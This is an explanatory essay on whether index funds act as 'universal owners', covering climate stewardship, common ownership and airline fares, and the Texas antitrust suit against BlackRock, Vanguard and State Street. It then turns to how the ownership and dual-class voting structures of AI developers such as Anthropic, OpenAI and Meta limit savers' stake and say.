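A fund could protect people without instructions from its savers if harm to them cost the fund money. An index fund owns part of almost every large listed company, so when one company damages another, the fund's loss on the second offsets its gain on the first. Some investors and law professors think this gives large funds a selfish reason to restrain companies that pollute or take dangerous risks. Some economists worry that it also gives them a reason to prefer high prices.

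An investor who owns a single company gains when that company's profit rises. An investor who owns every company gains when their combined value rises:

V = Σ wᵢπᵢ

Here πᵢ is the value today of company i's future profits, and wᵢ is the fraction of the company that the investor owns. An index fund owns roughly the same fraction of every company in its index, so it has an interest in their total profits, whichever company earns them. The sum has no term for wages, prices or health, so these matter to the fund only when they change some company's profit.

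### One decision, three results

Suppose company A can take a step that earns it $10 million and costs others $15 million. An investor who owns 1 percent of A and no other shares gains $100,000 and approves. If the whole cost falls on company B, an investor who owns 1 percent of each company gains $100,000 on A but loses $150,000 on B, so she would rather A did not take the step.

Whether the public should be glad of her refusal depends on what the step is.

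| Step that A takes | Who loses $15 million | Owner of A alone | Equal owner of A and B | Result for the public if the owner of both gets her way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases waste into a river | B, a brewer downstream | Approves | Refuses | The river stays clean |
| Cuts its prices | B, a rival | Approves | Refuses | Customers pay more |
| Releases waste near homes | Residents | Approves | Approves | Residents fall ill |

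In the price-cut case, the two companies' combined profit falls by $5 million. If the companies' costs stay the same, customers save that $5 million, and some people who couldn't afford to buy before now can. The owner of both companies would prefer that A compete less hard. In the last case, the cost doesn't appear in any company's accounts, so even an investor who owned every listed company in the world would approve.

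Most harms fall partly on companies and partly on people. An owner of the whole market opposes a company's action when the part of the harm that comes out of her companies' profits exceeds the gain. If the company gains $10 million and does $15 million of harm, she opposes the action only if more than two thirds of the harm falls on companies. If the harm were $1 billion, a little over 1 percent would be enough. Market-wide owners therefore have a much stronger reason to oppose disasters than ordinary unfairness.

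### The idea of the universal owner

A universal owner is an investor so widely diversified that it bears the costs its companies impose on one another. It can't escape a financial crisis or a badly educated workforce by selling one company and buying another, so it has a reason to try to prevent them. *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) traces this hopeful argument to *Watching the Watchers* (1996), by the American shareholder advocates Robert Monks and Nell Minow. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed it in *The Emergence of Universal Owners* (2000), arguing that a fund with a representative sample of the economy bears the cost of any inefficiency in it and gains from any improvement.

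Hawley and Jon Lukomnik explained in *Moving Beyond Modern Portfolio Theory* (2021) how investors could profit from prevention. Share prices depend partly on how risky investors think the whole market is. Suppose a company pays $5 a share every year indefinitely. If investors want a 5 percent return for the risk, the share is worth $100. If a danger to the economy recedes and they will accept 4.9 percent, the share is worth about $102. A 2 percent rise across the market would add $2,000 to the hospital technician's $100,000, while a 2 percent rise in her health insurer's value alone would add $2.

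The law professor Madison Condon argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that an investor with shares in both oil and food companies may gain overall if the oil companies cut their emissions, because a hotter climate hurts the food companies. Jeffrey Gordon, another law professor, argues more cautiously in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) that funds should concentrate on reducing risks to the whole market. He doubts that they can correct companies' harms to society in general, because savers have interests apart from their portfolios, share ownership is very unequal and much of the economy is in privately held companies.

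Condon and Gordon rely only on investors' financial interests, while Hart and Zingales also include shareholders' concern for others. The difference matters in law because trustees who must pursue financial returns can still accept a loss at one company to gain more elsewhere. According to Gosling, the duty to savers already applies to the whole portfolio, and a British committee on financial law confirmed this for pension trustees in 2024.

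The legal advantage also makes the theory tempting to people who want companies to behave better for other reasons. Lukomnik and Hawley's examples of risks to the whole market include climate change, antibiotic resistance, artificial intelligence, gender diversity and mining safety. Conservatives suspect that the theory is a way to bring progressive causes into investment. In response, Gosling proposes examining each cause separately.

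### Gosling's two tests and climate change

Gosling, a visiting fellow in law at the London School of Economics, proposes a double test for a goal. There must be credible evidence that reaching it would improve the portfolio's risk-adjusted returns, and evidence that investors can help bring it about without exposing their clients to excessive costs and risks. He applies both tests to a goal that many large investors have adopted, limiting global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels with little or no overshoot.

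The economic case for limiting climate change is strong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, reviewed studies that projected world output in 2100 would be 2 to 13 percent higher if warming stayed below 2°C than if it reached 3°C. Limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C added less than 5 percent in every study, and typically about 2 percent.

But the effect on share prices, which investors have to consider, is often the reverse. Gosling reports estimates by the asset manager abrdn and by Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund.

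| Estimated fall in the value of shares | Current policies, or about 3°C | 2°C | 1.5°C, or net zero by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| abrdn, 2021 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Norges Bank Investment Management, 2019, costs of cutting emissions only | 1% | 4% | 8% |

Timing explains much of this. Companies pay to cut emissions in the next few decades, but much of the damage they prevent would come later. Investors who want a 7 percent return would count $100 of damage in 2100 as about 67 cents today, while a government that discounted the future at 2 percent would count it as about $23.

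Roberto Tallarita found in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together have more than half the world's people but provide only 8 percent of the revenue of companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. Climate damage there can therefore be enormous without much effect on the funds.

Actuaries and climate scientists in Britain have called the reassuring estimates of portfolio losses implausible, and they have good grounds. The Norwegian fund's 2019 analysis put the physical damage from about 4°C of warming at only 4 percent of the portfolio's value. A model by the consultancy Ortec Finance and a group of actuaries found that world output in 2100 would be more than 60 percent lower at 4°C than below 2°C. Trustees can't use estimates that far apart to judge whether 1.5°C is better for the portfolio than 2°C. They still have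 reason to try to avoid 4°C, because the lower estimate leaves out most of the damage and is the less believable of the two. Gosling similarly concludes that the 1.5°C goal may or may not be best for savers' returns, but that trustees can reasonably want to prevent extreme warming.

The second test is harder to pass. Gosling's review of the research on what investors can achieve finds their influence extremely limited. A survey by Julian Kölbel and colleagues finds the strongest evidence for talking to companies, lending to green businesses that are short of money, and excluding companies that miss specific standards, but even these have modest effects.

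Part of the reason is that universal owners don't own everything. If listed oil companies produce less, private and state-owned ones can produce more. Company law is another obstacle. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock note in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* that directors owe their duties to their own company. In the earlier example, A's directors cannot justify giving up $10 million by pointing out that A's shareholders also own B. Kahan and Rock add that an asset manager owes duties to each fund separately, and its clean energy fund and its oil fund may gain from opposite policies.

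Defenders of universal ownership can reply that trustees don't have to be certain, because their legal duty is to act in good faith. Trustees of a fund that will pay pensions in 2070 have a sincere reason to worry about tipping points that current models omit. In its 2025 climate plan, the Norwegian fund says that a delayed response by governments would cost it more than staying on a 2°C path. This favours starting early, but it doesn't show that a 2°C path is better for the fund than doing little, since both scenarios involve dealing with climate change.

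Defenders can also point out that, besides voting, funds can ask governments for climate rules and press their companies to stop lobbying against them. This answers the objection about private and state-owned producers, at least within one country, because a law binds every company there and not just the one whose shareholders voted. Gosling thinks the evidence supports four approaches: lobbying of this kind by funds, realistic talks with companies, small investments in climate projects, and better estimates of climate risk. But an asset manager that asks for laws is using savers' money to influence politics without having asked most of them.

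Gosling expects the motive to come from asset owners such as pension funds, which have duties to the people whose money they hold. Asset managers earn too little from oversight to have the same motive. Dorothy Lund argues in *Asset Managers as Regulators* that they mostly want to please their clients, who are richer than the average person. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani suggest that managers may settle for making companies look green.

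### Common ownership and prices

The pessimistic version of the argument concerns common ownership, in which the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies. If the same funds own two rival airlines, a fare war between them transfers money from the funds to passengers. Managers who wanted to please such owners would compete less.

Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop gave the standard formula for this in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). They assumed that managers try to maximise the returns of their shareholders, including returns on those shareholders' other investments, and give more weight to shareholders with more influence. Company A then acts as if it were maximising

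πA + κπB

where κ is the profit weight, the value that A's managers put on a dollar of B's profit compared with a dollar of their own. It is

κ = Σ gᵢbᵢ / Σ gᵢaᵢ

Each shareholder i owns a fraction aᵢ of A and a fraction bᵢ of B, and has influence gᵢ over A's managers. Economists often assume that influence is proportional to shares, so gᵢ equals aᵢ.

Suppose an asset manager holds 10 percent of both airlines, another investor holds 10 percent of A and none of B, and thousands of people with tiny stakes own the rest of A. The tiny stakes add almost nothing to either sum. The top of the fraction is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the bottom is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so κ is 0.5. A's managers would value a dollar of B's profit at 50 cents. In the price-cut example, they would weigh a gain of $10 million against 0.5 × $15 million, or $7.5 million, and would still cut prices. If κ were above two thirds, they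 would not.

Economists use the same weights to adjust a common measure of competition. The ordinary concentration index, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of companies' market shares. If A and B each carry half the passengers on a route, it is 50² + 50², or 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The modified index adds a term for each pair of companies:

modified index = Σ sⱼ² + Σ κⱼₖsⱼsₖ

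The second sum covers every pair of different companies, counted in both directions, and s is market share. If κ is 0.5 in both directions, this sum adds 2 × 0.5 × 50 × 50, or 2,500. The route's score is then 7,500, halfway between the scores for two independent airlines and a monopoly.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied this on American air routes in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). On the average route, common ownership raised the concentration index by about ten times the increase that regulators' guidelines presumed harmful in a merger. Comparing each route with itself from 2001 to 2014, they found that fares rose when common ownership added more to the index. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than if the airlines had had separate owners.

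Fares might also rise for reasons unrelated to ownership, so Azar and colleagues studied an event outside the airline industry, BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager. The purchase combined the two firms' airline shares, and fares rose more on the routes where this increased common ownership most.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the evidence in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The part that common ownership adds to the index depends on both who owns the airlines and the airlines' market shares. When they separated the two, they found that the link with fares came from market shares, not from ownership or control.

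Suppose, for example, that A and B each have 40 percent of a route, and a discount airline, controlled by its founder, has the other 20. With κ at 0.5 between A and B and zero for the discount airline, common ownership adds 1,600 points. The discount airline then abandons the route, and A and B split its passengers. Common ownership now adds 2,500 points and fares rise, though nobody has bought or sold a share. Azar and colleagues allowed for ordinary concentration, which removes some of this effect but perhaps not all. Their BlackRock test is less exposed to this problem because the purchase was not about airlines. Even there, the size of the predicted change on each route depends on market shares.

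Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson object to the method more generally because prices and market shares affect each other. In *Common Ownership in America* (2021), they calculated that the average profit weight for S&P 500 companies rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017, mainly because more investors hold the whole market. A weight of 0.7 is just enough to stop the price cut in the example. If managers acted on such weights, competition among large American companies should have weakened drastically.

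*Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (2021), a separate study by Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, tested whether managers take account of their owners' other holdings when they set prices. In supermarket data, the theory that companies maximise only their own profit fitted better than the theory that they also consider those holdings. One study of cereal can't show how companies behave in every industry, but this is a more direct test than comparing prices with an index.

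The formula's treatment of influence may be its weakest part. If the asset manager with 10 percent of both airlines were A's only large shareholder, κ would be 1, and A would treat B's profits as its own. The same would be true if the manager held only 2 percent of each airline, but a shareholder that small seems unlikely to be able to make A stop competing, even if the rest of A's shares were widely scattered.

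In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz propose a way common ownership could weaken competition without anyone giving an order. They found that executives' wealth depends less on their own company's performance where common ownership is greater. Executives with less to gain work less hard at cutting costs, and a company with higher costs charges more and takes fewer customers from its rivals. This can happen even if executives don't know which other companies their shareholders own. It is enough that owners don't insist on pay that rewards hard competition, which an overstretched stewardship team can easily fail to do.

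This explanation is plausible, but the evidence on pay is mixed. When Gormley and Kim compared like with like, they found that index funds had no effect on how closely pay follows the share price. They studied index funds' stakes, not common ownership of rivals, so both findings could be right. On present evidence, wide ownership certainly gives investors a financial interest in softer competition, but it is uncertain whether companies act on it.

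Doubts about whether owners of the whole market raise airline fares also weaken the hope that they will restrain polluters. If they can't get airlines to raise fares, which executives would welcome, they will probably find it harder to get oil companies to produce less oil. Defenders can reply that a fund can openly publish a climate policy and ask for a vote on it, whereas openly asking companies to stop competing would invite prosecution. But the largest asset managers were taken to court despite their openness.

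### The coal case

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.* Two more states joined in January 2025. Producing less coal combines the pollution and price examples. It reduces emissions, which helps the public and perhaps the rest of the portfolio, but it also makes coal scarcer, so electricity customers may pay more and the owners of coal companies may earn more.

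The states say the three firms together owned between about 25 and 34 percent of seven listed coal producers, and smaller parts of two others. The firms joined investor groups that had promised to work towards net zero emissions, and sometimes voted against coal company directors over climate disclosure. Between 2019 and 2022 the companies' output fell 18 to 19 percent while market prices rose 21 to 25 percent. The figures come from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), which summarises the states' case.

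The decline may have other causes. The pandemic cut demand for electricity in 2020, and natural gas became much more expensive in 2021 and 2022, which pushed up the price of coal. According to government figures, total American coal output fell by about 16 percent over the same period, nearly as much as the nine companies' output did. But the states say that private producers in the South Powder River Basin, a large coal region in northeastern Wyoming, increased their output as prices rose. If so, that supports the claim that listed companies held back for some reason of their own, and also the objection that universal owners achieve little when producers they don't own can fill the gap.

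American competition law forbids acquiring or using shares in a way that may substantially reduce competition. It exempts people who buy shares solely as an investment and don't use them to substantially reduce competition. On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle refused to dismiss most of the coal case. He held that the exemption does not protect investors who use their votes, or other pressure, to reduce competition. He also relied on a 1957 decision in which the Supreme Court found that the chemical company du Pont's 23 percent stake in General Motors gave it enough influence to break the law. But du Pont was a single shareholder with products to sell to General Motors, while the coal case depends on adding together the stakes of three separate firms.

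At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not find that the firms had done anything wrong. Courthouse News reports that Kernodle understood the states to allege an agreement among investors to put pressure on companies in another industry. That distinction may matter later because the law automatically condemns an agreement among competitors to cut output, which the states did not allege. BlackRock called it absurd to think that mining firms had plotted with their own investors to produce less, according to the law firm Berman Tabacco's account of the ruling, *Federal Judge Allows Multi-State Antitrust Action to Proceed*.

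Vanguard settled the lawsuit in February 2026. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million and to follow a set of "passivity commitments" for five years. It will not press companies to cut carbon emissions, threaten to sell shares in order to influence a company, or belong to organisations that set emissions targets. It also cannot nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals, and it must offer voting choice in funds that hold at least half the assets of its American share funds (Kelley Drye, *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The recent growth of Vanguard's voting-choice programme may therefore be due partly to the lawsuit as well as to demand from savers.

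Under the settlement, Vanguard must seek the best long-term returns for the investors in each fund. This is also a universal owner's objective, since most of Vanguard's money is in funds that hold all or much of the market. But the settlement also bars Vanguard from asking any company to cut emissions, even if its analysts concluded that lower emissions would raise the value of the fund. This rule protects competition, but it removes one of the few tools that a universal owner had.

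BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the states' coal antitrust suit, arguing that too many markets and other parties stand between their investments and household electricity bills (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). Only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages on behalf of customers who had bought coal power indirectly, according to *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (MLex, 2026). *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (Jarvis, 2026) reported on 2 November 2026 that the judge had narrowed the case but let those two states' claims for electricity customers continue.

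The BlackRock case may now depend more on elections than on the legal arguments. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, three of the 13 plaintiff states. *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case* (Koenig, 2026) cites observers who say the change could end the suit. Texas leads the case, and Iowa is one of the two states seeking damages for electricity customers. Nathan Johnson, who takes over in Texas on 1 January 2027, intends to review all of his predecessor's lawsuits, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026). The other ten states could carry on without the three, but they would lose their lead office.

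Even if the case fails, it has already affected how asset managers behave. A firm that earns very little from pressing companies to change, and can face years of litigation for doing so, will usually do less of it.

### Which interests reach the portfolio

Owners of the whole market have a financial stake in more human interests than critics sometimes acknowledge. Most people benefit from economic growth, working infrastructure, an educated workforce and freedom from epidemics and financial crises, and so do companies in general. The value of a market-wide portfolio should be especially sensitive to catastrophes, because a large enough harm reduces profits even if most of it falls on people. If an AI developer could earn $10 million by releasing a system that helped criminals steal $1 billion, owners of the whole market would want the developer to withhold it as long as listed companies,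 such as banks and insurers, bore more than 1 percent of the losses.

When less competition raises prices, most households lose more as customers than they gain through their shares. They also lose when money moves from wages to profits. A fund that holds the whole market still records the higher profits as a gain for them.

Owners of the whole market have a little more reason to care about wages, because workers spend them. Suppose a company saves $100 in pay by replacing some staff with AI systems. The workers would have spent perhaps $90 of it, half of that with companies in the fund. If those companies would have kept 20 cents of each dollar as profit, they lose $9, and the fund is still $91 ahead. Even if every dollar of lost sales would have been profit, the loss would be only $45. If thousands of companies did the same at once, the fall in spending could set off further cuts, and an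 owner of the whole market would have more reason to worry about this than an owner of one company. But her concern would be sales, so spending by the rich or by governments would address it just as well as spending by workers.

A whole-market fund loses little when harm falls on people who have little money, work outside listed companies or live where those companies do little business. Pain, lost time and unfair treatment don't appear in company accounts unless they lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Governments can give the fund a financial reason to prevent such harm by fining companies for it, but then the protection comes from the government.

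When the insurer refuses the technician's $400 claim, it keeps the money. If she pays the hospital herself, no company in her fund loses anything. If she can't pay and the hospital is a non-profit, as many American hospitals are, the fund still gains $400. The fund breaks even only if the hospital belongs to a listed company that has to write off the bill. The fund would have a financial reason to object only if refusals did wider damage, for instance by keeping large numbers of other companies' employees off work.

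## AI companies that index funds miss or cannot influence

Most savers' funds own no shares in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, because its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Savers get none of the profits of a company their funds do not own, so even the weak reading of the ownership claim fails for such companies. The same funds own a good deal of Meta, the parent company of Facebook, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, can outvote all the other shareholders together. Savers get a share of the profits of companies like Meta but cannot direct them, so only the strong reading fails.

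### Why companies stay private

A private company chooses who may buy its shares. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell calculates from Federal Reserve data that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. By that estimate, an investor who bought every listed company would still miss almost a fifth of US corporate capital. The figure covers all kinds of businesses outside finance, including old family firms, so it is weak evidence about AI start-ups in particular.

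Trammell's main explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in its technology. Outsiders can put a price on a steel mill's furnaces, but an AI developer's most valuable assets may be methods that rivals would copy if the company described them. Small investors cannot investigate such a company, so they offer less for its shares than large private investors who can.

The venture capitalist Brotman (2026) writes in *I've spent 25 years in venture capital* that companies no longer need stock exchanges to raise large sums. OpenAI raised about $110 billion in March 2026 from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). That was more than SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised three months later in what was then the largest stock market listing in history. Companies that stay private also avoid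 costly disclosure rules and many shareholder lawsuits.

American law keeps most people out of these private sales. To buy in, an individual normally needs a net worth of $1 million, excluding her home, or an income above $200,000. The technician, with $100,000 saved, almost certainly would not qualify. Brotman, who earns his living from private investments, wants looser rules and a national investment fund that would buy into such companies for the public. But he concedes that agents and intermediaries take a cut at every stage, which would leave less for small savers.

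Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, found that the share of early-stage financing that came from wealthy American individuals tripled between 2004 and 2022. Using the expansion of a tax break that lets investors in small companies keep gains tax-free, they found that money from wealthy individuals made start-ups 5.6 percent more likely to stay private. In their simulations, the extra returns that wealthy people earned on early-stage investments explain 26 percent of the growth in the top 0.5 percent's share of wealth between 2010 and 2022. That result depends on how well they modelled a world without the extra returns, but it suggests that a substantial part of the growth at the top came from investments that index funds cannot make.

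### The cost of missing a few companies

Missing a handful of companies can matter a lot, because a small share of companies produces most of the stock market's gains. Hendrik Bessembinder's *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018) covered about 26,000 American stocks between 1926 and 2016. The best 4 percent of companies accounted for the whole market's gain over Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, and just 90 companies produced half of that gain.

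Suppose a fund puts $1 into each of 100 companies. Over several decades, 96 of the investments double, matching Treasury bills, and the other four grow to $27 each. The fund ends with $192 + $108 = $300, compared with $200 from Treasury bills. If the fund had missed one of the four and spread its $100 over the other 99 companies, it would have ended with about $276, losing about a quarter of its gain over Treasury bills.

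The best argument for index funds is that they hold the winners without having to guess which they are, but this works only if the winners are publicly listed while they grow. Amazon was worth less than half a billion dollars when it listed in 1997, so public investors got nearly all of its growth. Investors valued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it listed 20 months later at about $1.5 trillion. Some of that increase was new money from investors, but most of it was a gain for existing shareholders.

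Bessembinder studied listed companies, so his figures do not measure how much savers lose by missing private ones. Many start-ups fail, so savers who invest only after companies list avoid some bad investments as well as missing some very good ones. A fund that bought every start-up at the prices private investors pay might do no better than an ordinary index fund. Private valuations can also be too high. OpenAI sought at least $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, then cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

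### Where the AI developers stand in December 2026

Two of the main private AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February and listed on 12 June. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). In September, OpenAI postponed its listing after several incidents involving its AI systems, and it now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

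| Developer | Stock market status | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Listed since 2004 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 | Mark Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Seven founders; a trust elects most of the board |
| OpenAI | Private | A non-profit foundation, which appoints the board |

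Before its listing, Anthropic belonged mainly to its founders, its employees, technology companies and professional investors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists venture capital firms such as Menlo Ventures, which had invested about $1 billion and held a stake worth some $14 billion, and GIC, which invests Singapore's national reserves. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). The seven founders together still held about an eighth. The public bought 980 million shares, about 7 percent of the company.

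OpenAI's owners include its non-profit foundation, its employees and Microsoft, which held about 27 percent after a restructuring in October 2025. Later investors have reduced that share.

### How index providers admit new companies

Each index provider decides when to add a newly listed company, so the company may be in some index funds and not others. Nasdaq changed its rules in May 2026 so that a very large new company can join the Nasdaq 100 index 15 days after listing, instead of waiting at least three months. SpaceX joined on 7 July, and FTSE Russell and MSCI, two other large index providers, had already added it. S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its rules, so SpaceX cannot enter the S&P 500 for at least a year. These details come from *SpaceX is joining the Nasdaq 100* (Towfighi, 2026). S&P also requires a record of profits, and SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, according to *SpaceX joins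 the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (ABC Audio, 2026).

Index providers usually count only the shares available for trading. SpaceX was the sixth most valuable listed company in the United States, worth more than $2 trillion, but it had put less than 5 percent of its shares on the market. A Nasdaq 100 fund therefore held only about $1 of SpaceX for every $100 invested.

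If the technician had held her $100,000 in a Nasdaq 100 fund, about $1,000 of it would have been in SpaceX by July, compared with none in an S&P 500 fund. Anthropic, which also trades on Nasdaq, is large enough for the fast route into the Nasdaq 100, but S&P's waiting period keeps it out of the S&P 500 until at least November 2027.

Waiting to buy also has advantages. SpaceX's shares rose by roughly half in their first three days of trading, then lost nearly all of that gain within days. A fund that had to buy at the peak would have lost about a third of the money it spent on the shares.

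### Reaching private companies through listed ones

Defenders of the ownership claim can reply that savers owned part of these companies all along. An S&P 500 fund holds Amazon and Alphabet, so it held part of Anthropic before Anthropic listed. It also holds part of OpenAI through Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Some mutual funds buy private shares directly, and Fidelity's funds invested in SpaceX more than a decade before it listed. Traditional pension funds invest in venture capital, though much of the gain goes to employers.

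This indirect ownership is real but small. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, just before the listing the Anthropic stakes were worth about 5 percent of Amazon's market value and a little under 4 percent of Alphabet's. If the technician's fund has $4,000 of her savings in Amazon and $5,000 in Alphabet, she has about $200 of Anthropic through Amazon and $190 through Alphabet, or $390 in all. If her fund held all of Anthropic in the same proportion as it holds those two companies, she would have about $1,400.

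Anthropic had raised $141 billion by mid-2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At the listing price, the shares that existed before the sale were worth about $1 trillion, so earlier investors, founders and employees had gained a total of roughly $850 billion. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's and Google's part of that gain at about $260 billion, or around 30 percent.

Very little of that reached ordinary households. If American households had owned all of Amazon and Alphabet, in the same proportions as they own stock generally, the bottom half would have received 1.1 percent of the $260 billion. That is about $43 per household, leaving out workplace plans. The amount of stock an ordinary saver owns matters more than whether her fund could buy Anthropic early.

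Savers still become shareholders when a company lists late, and they share any growth from then on. But early investors in a successful company can multiply their money many times, and a company that lists at $1.5 trillion has much less room to multiply in value. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that index funds will keep missing fast-growing new sectors, and Trammell and Patel expect private ownership to widen inequality further.

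### How founders keep control of listed companies

Savers who own an AI developer through a fund often have no effective say in how it is run. Many technology companies have dual-class shares, which give some shareholders, usually the founders, many more votes per share than others.

Suppose a founder owns 10 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors own 90 million shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10 percent of the company but has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or about 53 percent, so he wins even if every other shareholder votes against him. If the company sold 10 million more one-vote shares, he would have exactly half the votes and lose his majority. Companies can avoid this by selling shares with no votes, as Google has done since 2014.

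Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes at Meta with roughly 13 percent of the shares. Page and Brin have a little over half the votes at Alphabet with about 12 percent of the shares. Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX. Even if every SpaceX share had carried one vote, the investors who bought in its listing would have had less than 5 percent of the votes.

Anthropic's arrangement is harder to dilute. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its listing, describes a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven founders holds that share. Amazon's and Google's shares have no votes, and public investors share the remaining votes. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas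 from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes one exception: if most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of the company's board. In thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

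A reasonable case for founder control is that an owner with most of the votes can refuse to do something profitable and harmful, and can block the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales blame for amoral drift. After Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Founders with fewer votes would find that promise harder to keep.

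Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology listings from 1980 onwards. Three years after listing, companies with dual-class shares were about 19 percentage points ahead of similar stocks, and companies with a single class were 2.4 points behind. This may be because investors compete to buy into the most promising companies, which can therefore insist on dual-class shares. In 2025, 41 percent of new American listings had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

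None of this supports the strong reading of the ownership claim. If a founder votes well, the public benefits from his judgment, not from savers' ownership, and savers can't remove him if he votes badly.

### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders have used the votes they have to ask companies about AI. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. Later that year the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of false information produced or spread by their AI systems. In December 2024 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Microsoft to report on the risks of training AI on improperly obtained data.

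None of the four proposals passed. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the one at Meta, the 17 percent of votes in favour came entirely from the 39 percent that other people hold, so about 44 percent of their votes supported it. Support among those who voted was probably higher, because some of the other shareholders did not vote.

| Company | Support | Support without the founders' votes |
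|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | about 37% | no controlling founder |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | about 36% | no controlling founder |
| Meta, May 2024 | about 17% | at least 44% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | about 18% | at least 36% |

Outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet supported AI proposals about as much as those at Apple and Microsoft did, but the founders' votes halved the proposals' overall share of the vote. Proposals to give every Meta share one vote have regularly won about a quarter of all votes, and well over half of the votes that Zuckerberg does not hold.

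The large asset managers mattered more at Apple and Microsoft. Norway's oil fund and the British asset manager Legal & General backed the Apple proposal. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in the year to June 2024, including those at Apple, Meta and Alphabet. BlackRock supported about 4 percent of those it considered worldwide.

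Vanguard held about 8 percent of Apple. If around six in ten Apple shares voted, Vanguard cast 13 or 14 percent of the votes, so its support alone could have raised support for the proposal to about half of the votes. At Meta, the asset managers could not have passed any proposal even if they had all voted together. All four proposals asked for a report, and even a successful one would normally only have advised the board, so none would have directly changed what an AI system does.

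### Controllers whom shareholders cannot reach

In his presentation *Index Investing and Corporate Governance in the Age of Impunity* (2026), the Brussels finance professor Marco Becht describes a move from "unbound" to "absolutist" controllers. Founders who held most of the votes could ignore how other shareholders voted, and private talks had little effect without votes behind them, but shareholders could still sue. Becht argues that lawsuits have now become ineffective against some controllers too.

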